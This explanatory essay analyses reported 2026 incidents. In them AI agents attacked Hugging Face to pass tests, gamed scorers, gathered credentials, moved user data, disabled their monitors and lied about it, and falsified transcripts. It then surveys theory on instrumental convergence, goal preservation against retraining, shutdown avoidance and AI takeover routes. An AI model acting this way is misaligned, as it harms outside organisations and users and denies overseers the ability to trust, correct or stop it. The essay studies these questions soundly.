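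To pass each test, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, but some tests were impossible, which their designers had not realised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 tests included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tests that the agents discussed with one another.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct data by cheating. Judging from their written reasoning, they expected the automatic scorer to reject the data because they had not obtained it in the intended way. METR found that the agents seemed to carry out the attack more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the data, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

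On the simplest reading, the agents broke into Hugging Face because they were looking for a way to pass a test people had given them, though nobody wanted them to do it that way. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless calls the incident a major warning shot. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help with that.

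Two of the findings fit this reading less well. One is that the agents pursued a passing score even when they knew they were not doing what the test was for. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more frequent during the run. This would be expected if the model had learned to pursue high scores for their own sake, which would be an independent goal. But a model that wanted to carry out its instructions and cared little about the means would have behaved in much the same way, because its instructions were to pass.

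Some agents also stopped working on their own tests. METR describes agents that risked failing in order to produce information for the group, and OpenAI describes some that collected access and credentials because the others might find them useful. One agent wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This looks like an instrumental goal that agents pursued even when it no longer served their original task. The goal was still related to scores, because the group's main projects were meant to help all its members pass.

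OpenAI later built an evaluation of how often a model would compromise computer systems in such tests. Adding the instructions and software used in its public chatbot could reduce the rate by more than a factor of 100. This favours the simpler reading, because a fixed final goal would probably not disappear so readily when the instructions changed. But the model could also have learned which settings call for obedience.

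Some agents refused to join in. One wrote that the others' activity was "clearly unethical", and a few even took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. This somewhat weakens the worry that copies of one network will never oppose each other. More than one model took part, but even copies of a single model had different tests and had read different messages, which may be enough to make them act differently. Messages could also make an agent behave worse. One that had hesitated to run unauthorised code went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go.

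METR lists the limits of its investigation. Its staff had six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had successfully falsified. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where it notes otherwise.

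### Other incidents of 2026

More cases became public over the autumn. In early September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI then acknowledged the episode and admitted not having disclosed it. Less than two weeks later, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six other cases, and it has since added more.

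In many of these cases, it is easy to see what the agent was trying to do for its user or trainer. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes two. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues got round its network restrictions to consult an outside chatbot. In June, another agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal while looking for figures on public spending on medicines.

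Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives two more examples from the September reports. A model looking for earnings figures in a California county used an access key without permission, failed to find the figures and invented them. Another had already found the right answer to a question about large lakes, but uploaded a file to the internet to have a source to cite. All four agents broke rules to carry out tasks people had given them, so their conduct fits the description of an unwanted step.

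In some other cases, the assigned task explains less of the system's behavior. OpenAI's agents also reached several US government websites while looking for public information, and some moved data for no purpose connected with their work. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere. An unreleased model put unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its work.

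An action that doesn't help with the task is not necessarily evidence of another goal. A network may repeat something that training once rewarded, just as a person may reach for the light switch out of habit during a power cut. Persistence would be stronger evidence of a goal. If someone blocked the uploads and the agent looked for another way to send the images, habit would be a much less convincing explanation.

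The cases of concealment are more worrying. During the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, several instances wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misconduct from the user. In October, two agents weakened the systems OpenAI uses to monitor them, and one then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI says both agents considered whether to keep the controls but took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them, according to a Financial Times account relayed in The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*.

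A misunderstanding could explain why an agent removed a monitor, but it explains the denial less well. The agent may have been hiding something, or it may have reported its work inaccurately, as language models often do. Training could also have rewarded hiding mistakes, in which case the agent's concealment was another means to a goal that people had set. A system with an independent goal would have strong reasons to disable its monitors and lie about it, but one episode with another plausible cause is not enough to show that this system had such a goal.

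*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) mentions in its headline an agent removing the "obligation to be subservient". The phrase could express a wish for independence, or the agent could have produced it without any lasting wish, having learned from the many human stories in which robots throw off their masters. To tell which, investigators would need to know whether the agent went on to do anything that its freedom made possible.

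### Apes, anecdotes and AI agents

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach sign language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water" and then "bird" near a swan, which many people took as a new word for the animal. She might equally have been pointing out the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and at first believed Nim could form sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what the teacher had just signed.

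In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this episode with research on *scheming*, where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, so they are unlikely to dismiss the danger. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They urge AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

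The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal applies less to the 2026 incidents. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and sorted tens of thousands of messages by topic. The attack also caused real damage at another company, whereas when researchers stage a scenario, it can be unclear whether the model thought it was fiction.

The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are closer to one observation than to 700, because they read one another's messages and adopted one another's aims. The published cases are also not a random sample. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general called "only one of 80 known incidents" (CNA, *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*). The suit alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 of the 80 public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió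 haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

It is also hard to judge how rare such behaviour is. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of records and has told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Eighty incidents could be a very small fraction of the agents' actions, or of their misbehaviour.

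The criticism about attributing human traits still has some force. METR writes that agents "expressed great excitement" when they discovered the others, and quotes one that exclaimed "OH MY GOD!". A network trained on human writing would produce such words in that situation whether or not anything in it resembles excitement. The words may reflect the writing it learned from, as Nim's signs may have reflected his teachers.

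The agents' written reasoning is more useful when it matches their actions. An agent that wrote about the scorer and then spent days investigating it was directing its actions at the scorer, as the definition of a goal requires, even if the agent felt nothing. Summerfield and colleagues' warning therefore weakens claims about what agents felt more than claims about what they were trying to achieve.

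Researchers can improve a weak theory by stating in advance what each explanation predicts, then testing it. OpenAI did part of this when it measured how much its usual instructions and software reduced the tendency to break into systems. METR has proposed that independent investigators go further. The Decoder's list of questions includes whether the misbehaviour comes from particular training runs, and whether the agent would have done something more serious under different circumstances. Answering the second question would help distinguish a fixed aim from a reaction to an impossible test.

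### Whether models have goals of their own

The Hugging Face attack is hard to reconcile with Samuel's view that a machine's intentions all come from its programmer. OpenAI's engineers wanted to measure an ability, and none of them wrote a rule that led from that aim to an attack on another company. Heylighen's more recent claim that AI's goals come from its users holds only in a weaker form. The agents' search for a passing score began with a task that people had set, but some of the agents later worked for a group that no user knew about.

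Mazeika and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that models already have values and that these should be examined and changed directly. Their evidence shows that models can rank outcomes consistently when asked, but the ranking would guide a model's actions only if the model also used it when working on a task. In the incidents of 2026, some agents were determined to finish tasks, get good scores or help other agents, while other copies in similar circumstances declined, and nothing in the incidents shows agents defending a consistent ranking of outcomes.

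These systems are agents by the definition used here, and they have instrumental goals that their makers did not want. The strongest candidate for an independent goal is the pursuit of high scores, because training can produce it in a known way and there is some evidence that training rewarded this behavior. The evidence would be much stronger if a model kept seeking high scores where no one had set a test, gave up something it otherwise pursued to get them, and continued after its instructions had changed.

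## How a difference in goals becomes a conflict

A difference in goals becomes a conflict when both goals require the same limited resources. An AI system that pursued high scores for their own sake would have a goal its owners don't share, but that alone would harm nobody. Similarly, a neighbour who grows roses and one who builds model railways have no reason to quarrel until one wants to extend his railway into the other's flower bed. How much harm a conflict causes depends on more than how much the goals differ.

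### Dividing a hundred units

Suppose an island has 100 units of land, each of which can be farmland or woodland. The islanders need both, and they value having a units of farmland and b units of woodland at √(ab). An equal split is best for them, with a value of √(50 × 50) = 50.

Suppose a system takes over the division. If its goal counts only farmland, it clears all the woodland, and the islanders are left with √(100 × 0) = 0, even though the system wants one of the two things they want and nothing they dislike. If its goal is a^0.9·b^0.1, it divides the land in proportion to the exponents, with 90 units for farmland and 10 for woodland. The islanders then have √(90 × 10) = 30, so even a slight concern for woodland saves more than half of what they had.

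These losses also depend on whether one good can make up for a shortage of the other. If the islanders valued a + b, as they might with two equally good pastures, the system could give everything to a and they would lose nothing. The table adds two more cases and scales each formula so that its best result is 50.

| How people value the two goods | 50 of a, 50 of b | 90 of a, 10 of b | 100 of a, none of b |
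|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2: one fully replaces the other | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| (√a + √b)²/4: one partly replaces the other | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| √(ab): each is worthless without the other | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| The smaller of a and b: only the scarcer good counts | 50 | 10 | 0 |

The harm also depends on how much power the system has. If the system that ignores woodland controls only half the land, it farms its 50 units, the islanders leave all of theirs as forest, and the result is still 50. If it controls 75 units, the result is about 43. At 90 units it is 30, and at 99 it is about 10, so most of the damage occurs as the system gains control of the last part of the land. A system with no concern for woodland that controls 90 units does the same harm as the system with a slight concern that controls all 100.

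The harm therefore depends on how much the goals differ, how far one good can replace another, and how power is divided. Step 3 of the argument, that artificial systems lack the biological limit on divergence, concerns only the difference in goals.

### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the case in which the system ignores woodland. In its model, a human wants to improve the world but can act only through a powerful robot. The human cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and increasing any feature uses up some of what is limited. Nobody can list everything they care about, so the robot's goal covers only J of these L features. The robot then changes the world gradually, and its score on that goal rises towards the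 maximum, or without limit if there is no maximum.

Their first theorem shows that if a robot's changes eventually settle down, every feature missing from its goal ends at the lowest level it can reach. If some of a missing feature could still be removed, the robot could remove a little more, spend the freed resources on a feature in its goal, and raise its score, so its changes would not yet have settled. The robot needs no hostility to do this, since it treats anything outside its goal as a source of resources.

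The lowest level may be bearable, and the second theorem gives the condition under which it is not. Take any level of human utility u, however dismal. If at least one missing feature can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push utility below u, provided that the set of states

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every u. Here C(s) ≤ 0 means that the state s is possible, and U(s) is its utility for the human. "Compact" means roughly that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. The theorem also holds in reverse, so where the condition fails, ruin is not guaranteed for every incomplete goal. It fails when people value a + b, because b can then fall for ever while a rises to compensate.

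Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions. If each further unit of resources spent on a feature adds less to human utility than the last, gains in the listed features eventually can't make up for the loss of the others. Many things people want have diminishing returns; for example, a hungry family values its first loaf of bread far more than its hundredth.

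Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. The total rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5, so a company that judged the system by its first few months would be pleased with it. But the system keeps increasing revenue and engagement until they reach about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, assuming they can't go lower. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

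The theorem describes where the process ends but doesn't estimate how long it takes. A weak system might never get beyond the stage where everyone gains. The model also has no rival who controls some of the resources, as the islanders did when they kept half their land. In its basic form, it also assumes that the robot's goal never changes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then relax some of these assumptions. If the robot leaves every feature missing from its goal unchanged, a higher score is a real gain, but it is hard to build a robot that preserves many things nobody has written down. Alternatively, the human can revise the goal at regular intervals. This does not help if the robot destroys a great deal for a tiny gain, in which case it is safest to switch the robot off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing, the human can keep listing whatever currently matters most per unit of resources,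 and each round improves the world as long as some features matter more than others. This works only if the robot changes the world no faster than the human can react and does not interfere with the revisions.

### The strong form of Goodhart's law

The website is an example of a stronger form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure past a certain point makes the thing people wanted worse than if nobody had tried to improve it. The second theorem gives conditions under which this must happen.

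In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the most extreme version of this claim, that almost any goal would cause human extinction if a system pursued it without limit. They take no position on whether it is true but set out the argument for it. People can't state their values completely, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take apart the surroundings humans need to live, since almost anything can serve as material. Restrictions won't hold a powerful enough system, because it could act through people, copy itself elsewhere, dismantle whatever restrains it, or do something its designers never thought of.

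Testing this argument requires a model that includes the things the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues give the analogy of a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, which a model with a stationary Moon cannot settle. A model of extinction would need humans made of parts that a system can take apart, and restrictions that exist in the same world as the system. By this standard, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model cannot settle the matter, because it represents what people value as a ready-made list of numbers and gives the robot no way to tamper with the person who revises its goal.

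Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all the necessary features would be too complicated to solve. If so, the danger might be real even if it could not be proved with present formal methods. The extreme version therefore remains unproved. Even a proof would be of little use for predicting the near future, because "without limit" does not specify how much optimisation is too much.

### Whether small differences are harmless

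Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks such arguments concentrate on the wrong kind of error. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she takes up Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. He argued that if a machine's goal left out just one thing, such as the human dislike of boredom, the result might be a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that this shows only what happens when a component is missing entirely. A face without a nose is hardly a face, but networks that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. If training produces small shifts in many components, the result may be acceptable. She also points out that human values differ from person to person, so a system whose values fell within the human range would be no worse for anyone than rule by some other human.

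The island supports her up to a point. If the system's goal is a^w·b^(1−w), it gives a share w of the land to farming, and the islanders get 100√(w(1−w)). Writing w = 0.5 + e, where e is the error in the weight, this becomes

50√(1 − 4e²) ≈ 50(1 − 2e²).

The islanders lose 0.02% of the value with an error of 0.01, and 2% with an error of 0.1. Small errors matter so little because value changes slowly near the best division, as height does near the top of a rounded hill.

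But the same error causes ten times the loss when only the scarcer good counts. A division of 60 to 40 then leaves 40 units of that good instead of 50, a loss of 20%. An error in the system's goal can do more harm. Suppose the system maximises 0.51a + 0.49b. Its weights are within 0.01 of equal, so they almost match the islanders' own. But each unit of land adds slightly more to its total as farmland, so it fells every tree and leaves the islanders with nothing they value. Its mistake is to treat a gain in one good as making up for any loss of the other. A small error in describing what people want can therefore lead a system to act very differently from how they want.

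The comparison with faces is also limited, because the networks learned from photographs in which nearly everyone had a nose, and people judge them on similar pictures. Like the apple-picking robot, a system may do well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones, such as when it has power that nobody can check. Engineers who reward only what they can measure sometimes give a component a weight of zero, as the website's designers did. Grace's objection is most convincing for a system that learned from broad human examples and works in familiar conditions.

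### Why different goals lead to the same means

The islanders lost nothing when the system controlled only half the island, assuming it left them the other half. But a system that cares only about farmland could turn their 50 units of forest into 50 more units of farmland, so it has a reason to take the forest even if it isn't hostile to the islanders.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro generalised this thought in 2008, arguing that any advanced AI system would have "basic drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into a list of five instrumental goals that would help with almost any final goal: survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

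The second of these matters for the proposal that humans should keep revising a robot's goal. A system that wants farmland can predict that there will be less of it if people retrain the system to want woodland. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, regardless of how it values woodland. Bostrom considers keeping the same goal more basic than survival for software. A program can copy itself or move to another machine, so it may not matter if one body is lost, but a copy with a different goal would not help achieve the original one.

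Even a system with a modest goal may keep finding uses for more resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to check the count and whether each paperclip meets the specification, then check again. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but the system will keep checking if doing so has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

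He qualifies the list in several ways. Better reasoning isn't always worth the resources it takes. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may also change its final goals on purpose. It might come to value promise-keeping for its own sake, for instance, so that others can trust it in a bargain. An agent with rivals of similar strength may find that they already hold the resources it would have taken. A system therefore has the most reason to acquire resources without limit when it no longer has serious rivals.

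Bostrom warns that a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi may cooperate with people for years because it needs their electricity. If it predicted that it could calculate more digits without people, it would immediately stop cooperating. Its past cooperation would not be evidence that it would continue, because it cooperated only while that was useful.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

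Critics have suspected that the idea projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tested this by asking which behaviour would be best for many different goals. They used a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward over time.

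They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the total reward the best policy earns from there. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing as γ approaches 1.

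For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off permanently stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average value of one such number. If an agent cares mostly about the long run and can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is about 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is about 3/4.

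Suppose a machine must choose between two paths. The left path leads to permanent shutdown, and the right path leads to three rooms, any of which it can stay in indefinitely. If the rewards are random, each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best only one time in four. With a thousand rooms, it would be best about one time in a thousand.

The proof does not assume that rewards are random. If a reward function makes the left path best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one particular room makes the right path best. Each reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with one that favours staying on, so among all the ways of rearranging the same rewards, at least half favour the right path or leave the two tied. In the video game Pac-Man, where moving left might get the player caught by a ghost, most reward functions make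 it best to avoid that move, including many unrelated to the usual score.

The theorem shows that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any instinct for survival, but not that real systems will act on that reason. It also relies on strong assumptions. The agent always knows which state it is in and behaves optimally, and for the result on shutdown, its only goal is to maximize its average reward over an endless future. The different parts of its world must also be similar enough for the swap to work.

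"Most" is weaker than it sounds here, because the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Engineers do not choose reward functions at random, and they could deliberately choose one that makes shutting down the best action when a person asks for it. Turner and colleagues accept this but warn that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to find.

Turner and colleagues also show that gaining power is sometimes not the best way to pursue a goal. In one of their examples, the step that gives an agent more power is the best step for only a third of random reward functions. Their definition of power depends on an agent knowing what to do with its options. Anyone in a shop can pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win the lottery, because they don't know which ticket will win. Turner and colleagues add that they don't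 yet understand when agents that seek power in this sense would take it from others, which is what concerns humans most.

### Whether agents would pursue what is useful

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis of instrumental convergence differently. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires (as Bostrom predicted), and keep more choices open for later. He finds no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the result supports the prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

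Some of these tendencies can be very slight. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D. If it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1, the coin toss is worth the average of two such numbers, which is seldom very high. The coin toss is the best option 29% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. An observer would have to watch many such agents to notice any preference.

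But real systems don't get their desires at random, and this could make the tendency stronger or weaker. A company that trains a system on long, open-ended tasks would probably reward it for collecting information and access that might be useful later. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents gathered credentials in case they needed them later. If a company instead trained a system to finish small tasks and stop, extra resources would be of little use to it.

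In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) criticises the leading theorems of this kind. He separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines: that certain things would help an agent reach its goals, and that agents are likely to pursue those things. Becoming prime minister would help with almost any political aim, yet most people with political aims never try, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Likewise, whether a system tries to gain power depends on how much effort and risk the attempt would involve and what else the system could do. This gives some reassurance about present systems, but less about a system that could take power with little effort or risk.

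*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions the reasoning behind the list by examining what it means for a step to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the probability of success is enough, then counting the 32 paperclips for the thousandth time promotes the goal, but it is far from obvious that such a tiny gain gives a strong reason to act. The paper argues that neither of two leading accounts of promotion supports the conclusion that a system pursuing a goal would be dangerous.

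*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. Rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. A man who gives up wanting to be a pianist isn't irrational when he sells his piano. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't remove the danger. A man who still wants to be a pianist has a reason to refuse a drug that would end that wish, and a system that wants farmland has the same kind of reason to avoid retraining.

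An agent may also want power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power but do not therefore wipe out all their competitors, since they may care at least a little about the people who live in them. On the island, a little concern for woodland preserved 60% of the value. How far a little concern for humans would protect them depends on how much the system would have to give up to provide what they need.

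### Law and trade instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the worry about values is largely misplaced. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he argues that people inherited a fear of strangers from ancestors who could keep the peace only with those they knew. Over the last few thousand years, he says, humans have learned to live with people who look, talk and act differently, through trade, contracts, law and treaties. These methods work between parties similar enough to use them, even if their values differ. A Danish coffee importer needs to know that a Brazilian grower will deliver the beans, but not what he believes about God or the good life.

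Hanson's 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values* applies this to machines that far surpass humans. He compares humans to people choosing a country to retire to. Pensioners have few skills to offer, so they care most that the locals respect their property. If the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, he expects people to live comfortably on their savings, though no longer in a central role. The proposal is attractive because an economy of machines could be so rich that even a tiny human share would buy a great deal.

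Economic theory offers him some support. A *principal-agent problem* arises when one person relies on another whose interests differ, as a car owner relies on a mechanic. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites a result from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort. If both sides know the same things, the owner can write a contract that makes the mechanic do exactly what the owner would have done, even though their interests conflict. The paper concludes that the problem arises partly from missing information, not from the difference in values alone.

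With a very capable system, though, people would lack a great deal of information. A car owner can at least ask a second mechanic, but people who can't follow what a system is doing may have nobody to ask except another such system. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) adds that complete contracts are routinely impossible even between humans, because nobody can foresee every situation and it costs too much to write them all down. It argues that the rewards engineers give to AI systems are incomplete in the same way. Human contracts work despite their gaps partly because courts fill them in using shared ideas of what is reasonable, and a machine might not have those ideas.

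Law also needs someone to enforce it. A reader of *Prefer Law to Values* remarked that if engineers can build robots that value obeying the law, they could presumably give them other good values too. Hanson can answer that the robots needn't value the law if they would lose too much by breaking it. Suppose the islanders hold 50 units, and a system that wants only farmland would use up more than 50 units of its own to seize those. The system will leave the islanders alone even though it doesn't value the law. But if better weapons let it seize the 50 units by using up only 10, the islanders' title to the land no longer protects them, and they are safe only if the system cares about them or fears someone else.

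Hanson's best answer is that other machines would object. If a court lets one party seize the savings of the weak, everyone who might become weak has reason to worry about their own savings. But a legal system can reliably protect its main members and still abandon outsiders. In 1832, the United States Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory. Six years later, soldiers drove most of the Cherokee from their land, yet American merchants continued to trust American contracts. Machines might be able to distinguish themselves from humans even more easily than settlers could distinguish themselves from the Cherokee.

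Trade has a similar weakness. It can benefit both sides even if one is worse at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does comparatively best. But this doesn't guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries and tractors spread, but their work no longer paid for their feed, so the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than four fifths between 1915 and 1960. Unlike horses, humans own property and can vote, so they could live on rents and dividends even if their work lost its value. They would then depend on the law, and on whoever enforces it, to protect that income.

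## How humans could lose control of the world

People who lived on rents and dividends in an economy of machines could be comfortable and still have no say in the future. Whether they would have lost control depends on what "control" means, and much writing on AI warns about losing control without defining it.

### What control consists of

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does, and an honest lottery player doesn't control the result, because a win would be luck. Control doesn't require power over anyone else, and power over something isn't always enough for control, as with a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because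 he cannot cook.

Control in this sense has four requirements. The controller, which may be a person, firm or country, must be able to set goals and to change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. It must continually observe its surroundings, decide what to do, act, and observe what the action changed. It needs a wide enough range of responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the people and machines it relies on must have goals compatible with its own where their work overlaps. A delivery company, for example, needs its drivers to want the parcels to arrive, but it can ignore their unrelated goals, such as learning the guitar.

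The requirement about responses comes from W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped to found the study of control in machines and animals. The mathematics behind his *law of requisite variety* is simple. Suppose D different disturbances can occur, a controller has R responses, and the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. Each outcome can then arise at most once for each response, so the D disturbances must lead to at least D/R different outcomes. For example, if a heater has three settings and there are twelve possible temperatures outside, the office will end up at four or more different temperatures. Holding it at one temperature would take twelve settings, and more careful observation could not make up for the missing ones. Speed also matters, since a thermostat that read the temperature once a year would be useless however powerful the heater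 was.

AI can undermine each requirement for a person, an organisation or all of humanity. Most of the examples below for people and organisations come from Chin and colleagues, while those for humanity are hypothetical.

| What fails | One person | An organisation | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | A chatbot draws a user into a delusion, and he pursues things that cannot happen | A government relies on an AI system's advice about whether to go to war | Machines make plans so fast that no parliament can debate them |
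| Observing and correcting | A reader forms her view of the world from posts that an algorithm selected | A police force arrests people on the word of a biased face-recognition system | Only AI systems can check what other AI systems are doing |
| Having enough responses | An employee who has used AI for years can no longer do the work without it | A court receives more fake evidence than it can examine | Power, water and food supplies fail in many countries at once |
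| Relying on others with compatible goals | A shopping assistant recommends whatever earns its maker a commission | An airline's chatbot promises a discount that company policy rules out | The world economy grows by producing things for machines while people go short |

People can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. Air Canada lost control of what its chatbot promised, but it still ran the airline. One party may also lose control to another, as when a ruler uses AI to watch his subjects. And people can lose control without any machine gaining it. A court that receives too much fake evidence has less control over its verdicts, even though human judges still reach them.

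Humanity has sometimes met all four requirements for control, although some critics argue that it never had any control to lose. In 1987 governments agreed to protect the ozone layer. They measured the gases that were destroying it, tightened the limits when the first ones proved too weak, and found substitutes for nearly every use. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. Humanity has had far less control over its carbon emissions. Since control varies from goal to goal, it makes sense to ask which goals people would lose the ability to set and reach.

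### Control over machines and control over outcomes

Most definitions of loss of control are about control over the AI systems themselves. Chin and colleagues count the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and others, among the works that describe it as AI systems operating outside human control. Such a definition includes an agent that escapes from a test and sends harmless messages, as a small case, but not a world where every machine obeys its owner and most people can no longer influence anything important.

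Under Chin and colleagues' definition, by contrast, people could keep control of what they care about without controlling the machines, much as villagers who cannot control a river can avoid floods by building on higher ground. The definition's drawback is its breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that AI far short of superintelligence can already cause losses of control in their sense, and that such losses have long been possible. The argument about artificial systems concerns a loss on the scale of humanity, where humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the systems that shape outcomes.

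The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms of such a loss in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, according to a summary by Chin and colleagues. AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), deprive them of the means to get what they want (incapacitation), or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). The comfortable pensioners of Hanson's machine economy would avoid the first two but would still be disenfranchised.

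### The sudden route

In the sudden route, AI systems with goals of their own gain so much power that nobody can take it back. Christiano described a version of this in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, speaking only for himself, although he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation two months earlier. In the transcript, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and coming to "call the shots" in the sense that humans do today. Donald Trump would be as ineffective at stopping them as a private citizen would be at stopping the US military.

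Christiano's account begins with models that learn in training to seek high scores. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly, and people who might find out become an obstacle. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports what could follow. The systems would prefer people to be distracted, or to depend on equipment the systems had already hacked. They might take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, growing stronger at each step until they had displaced humans altogether.

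A machine trying to take control could recruit human allies, as conquerors have often done. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital with the help of tens of thousands of local people, many of whom hated Aztec rule and expected to gain from its fall. They did not need to share his goals. A machine that still needed people to run power stations could likewise offer them money, or victory over a rival. The comparison is imperfect, because Cortés also benefited from smallpox, which killed many of the defenders, and from more Spaniards arriving by sea.

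According to Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, Christiano thinks the July attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. These differences are large, because agents that want to pass a test have little reason to hold on to power once they have passed, and a takeover requires a goal that gives them such a reason. Christiano is concerned about what the same kind of failure would look like with the AI systems of 2028.

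### How fast power could shift

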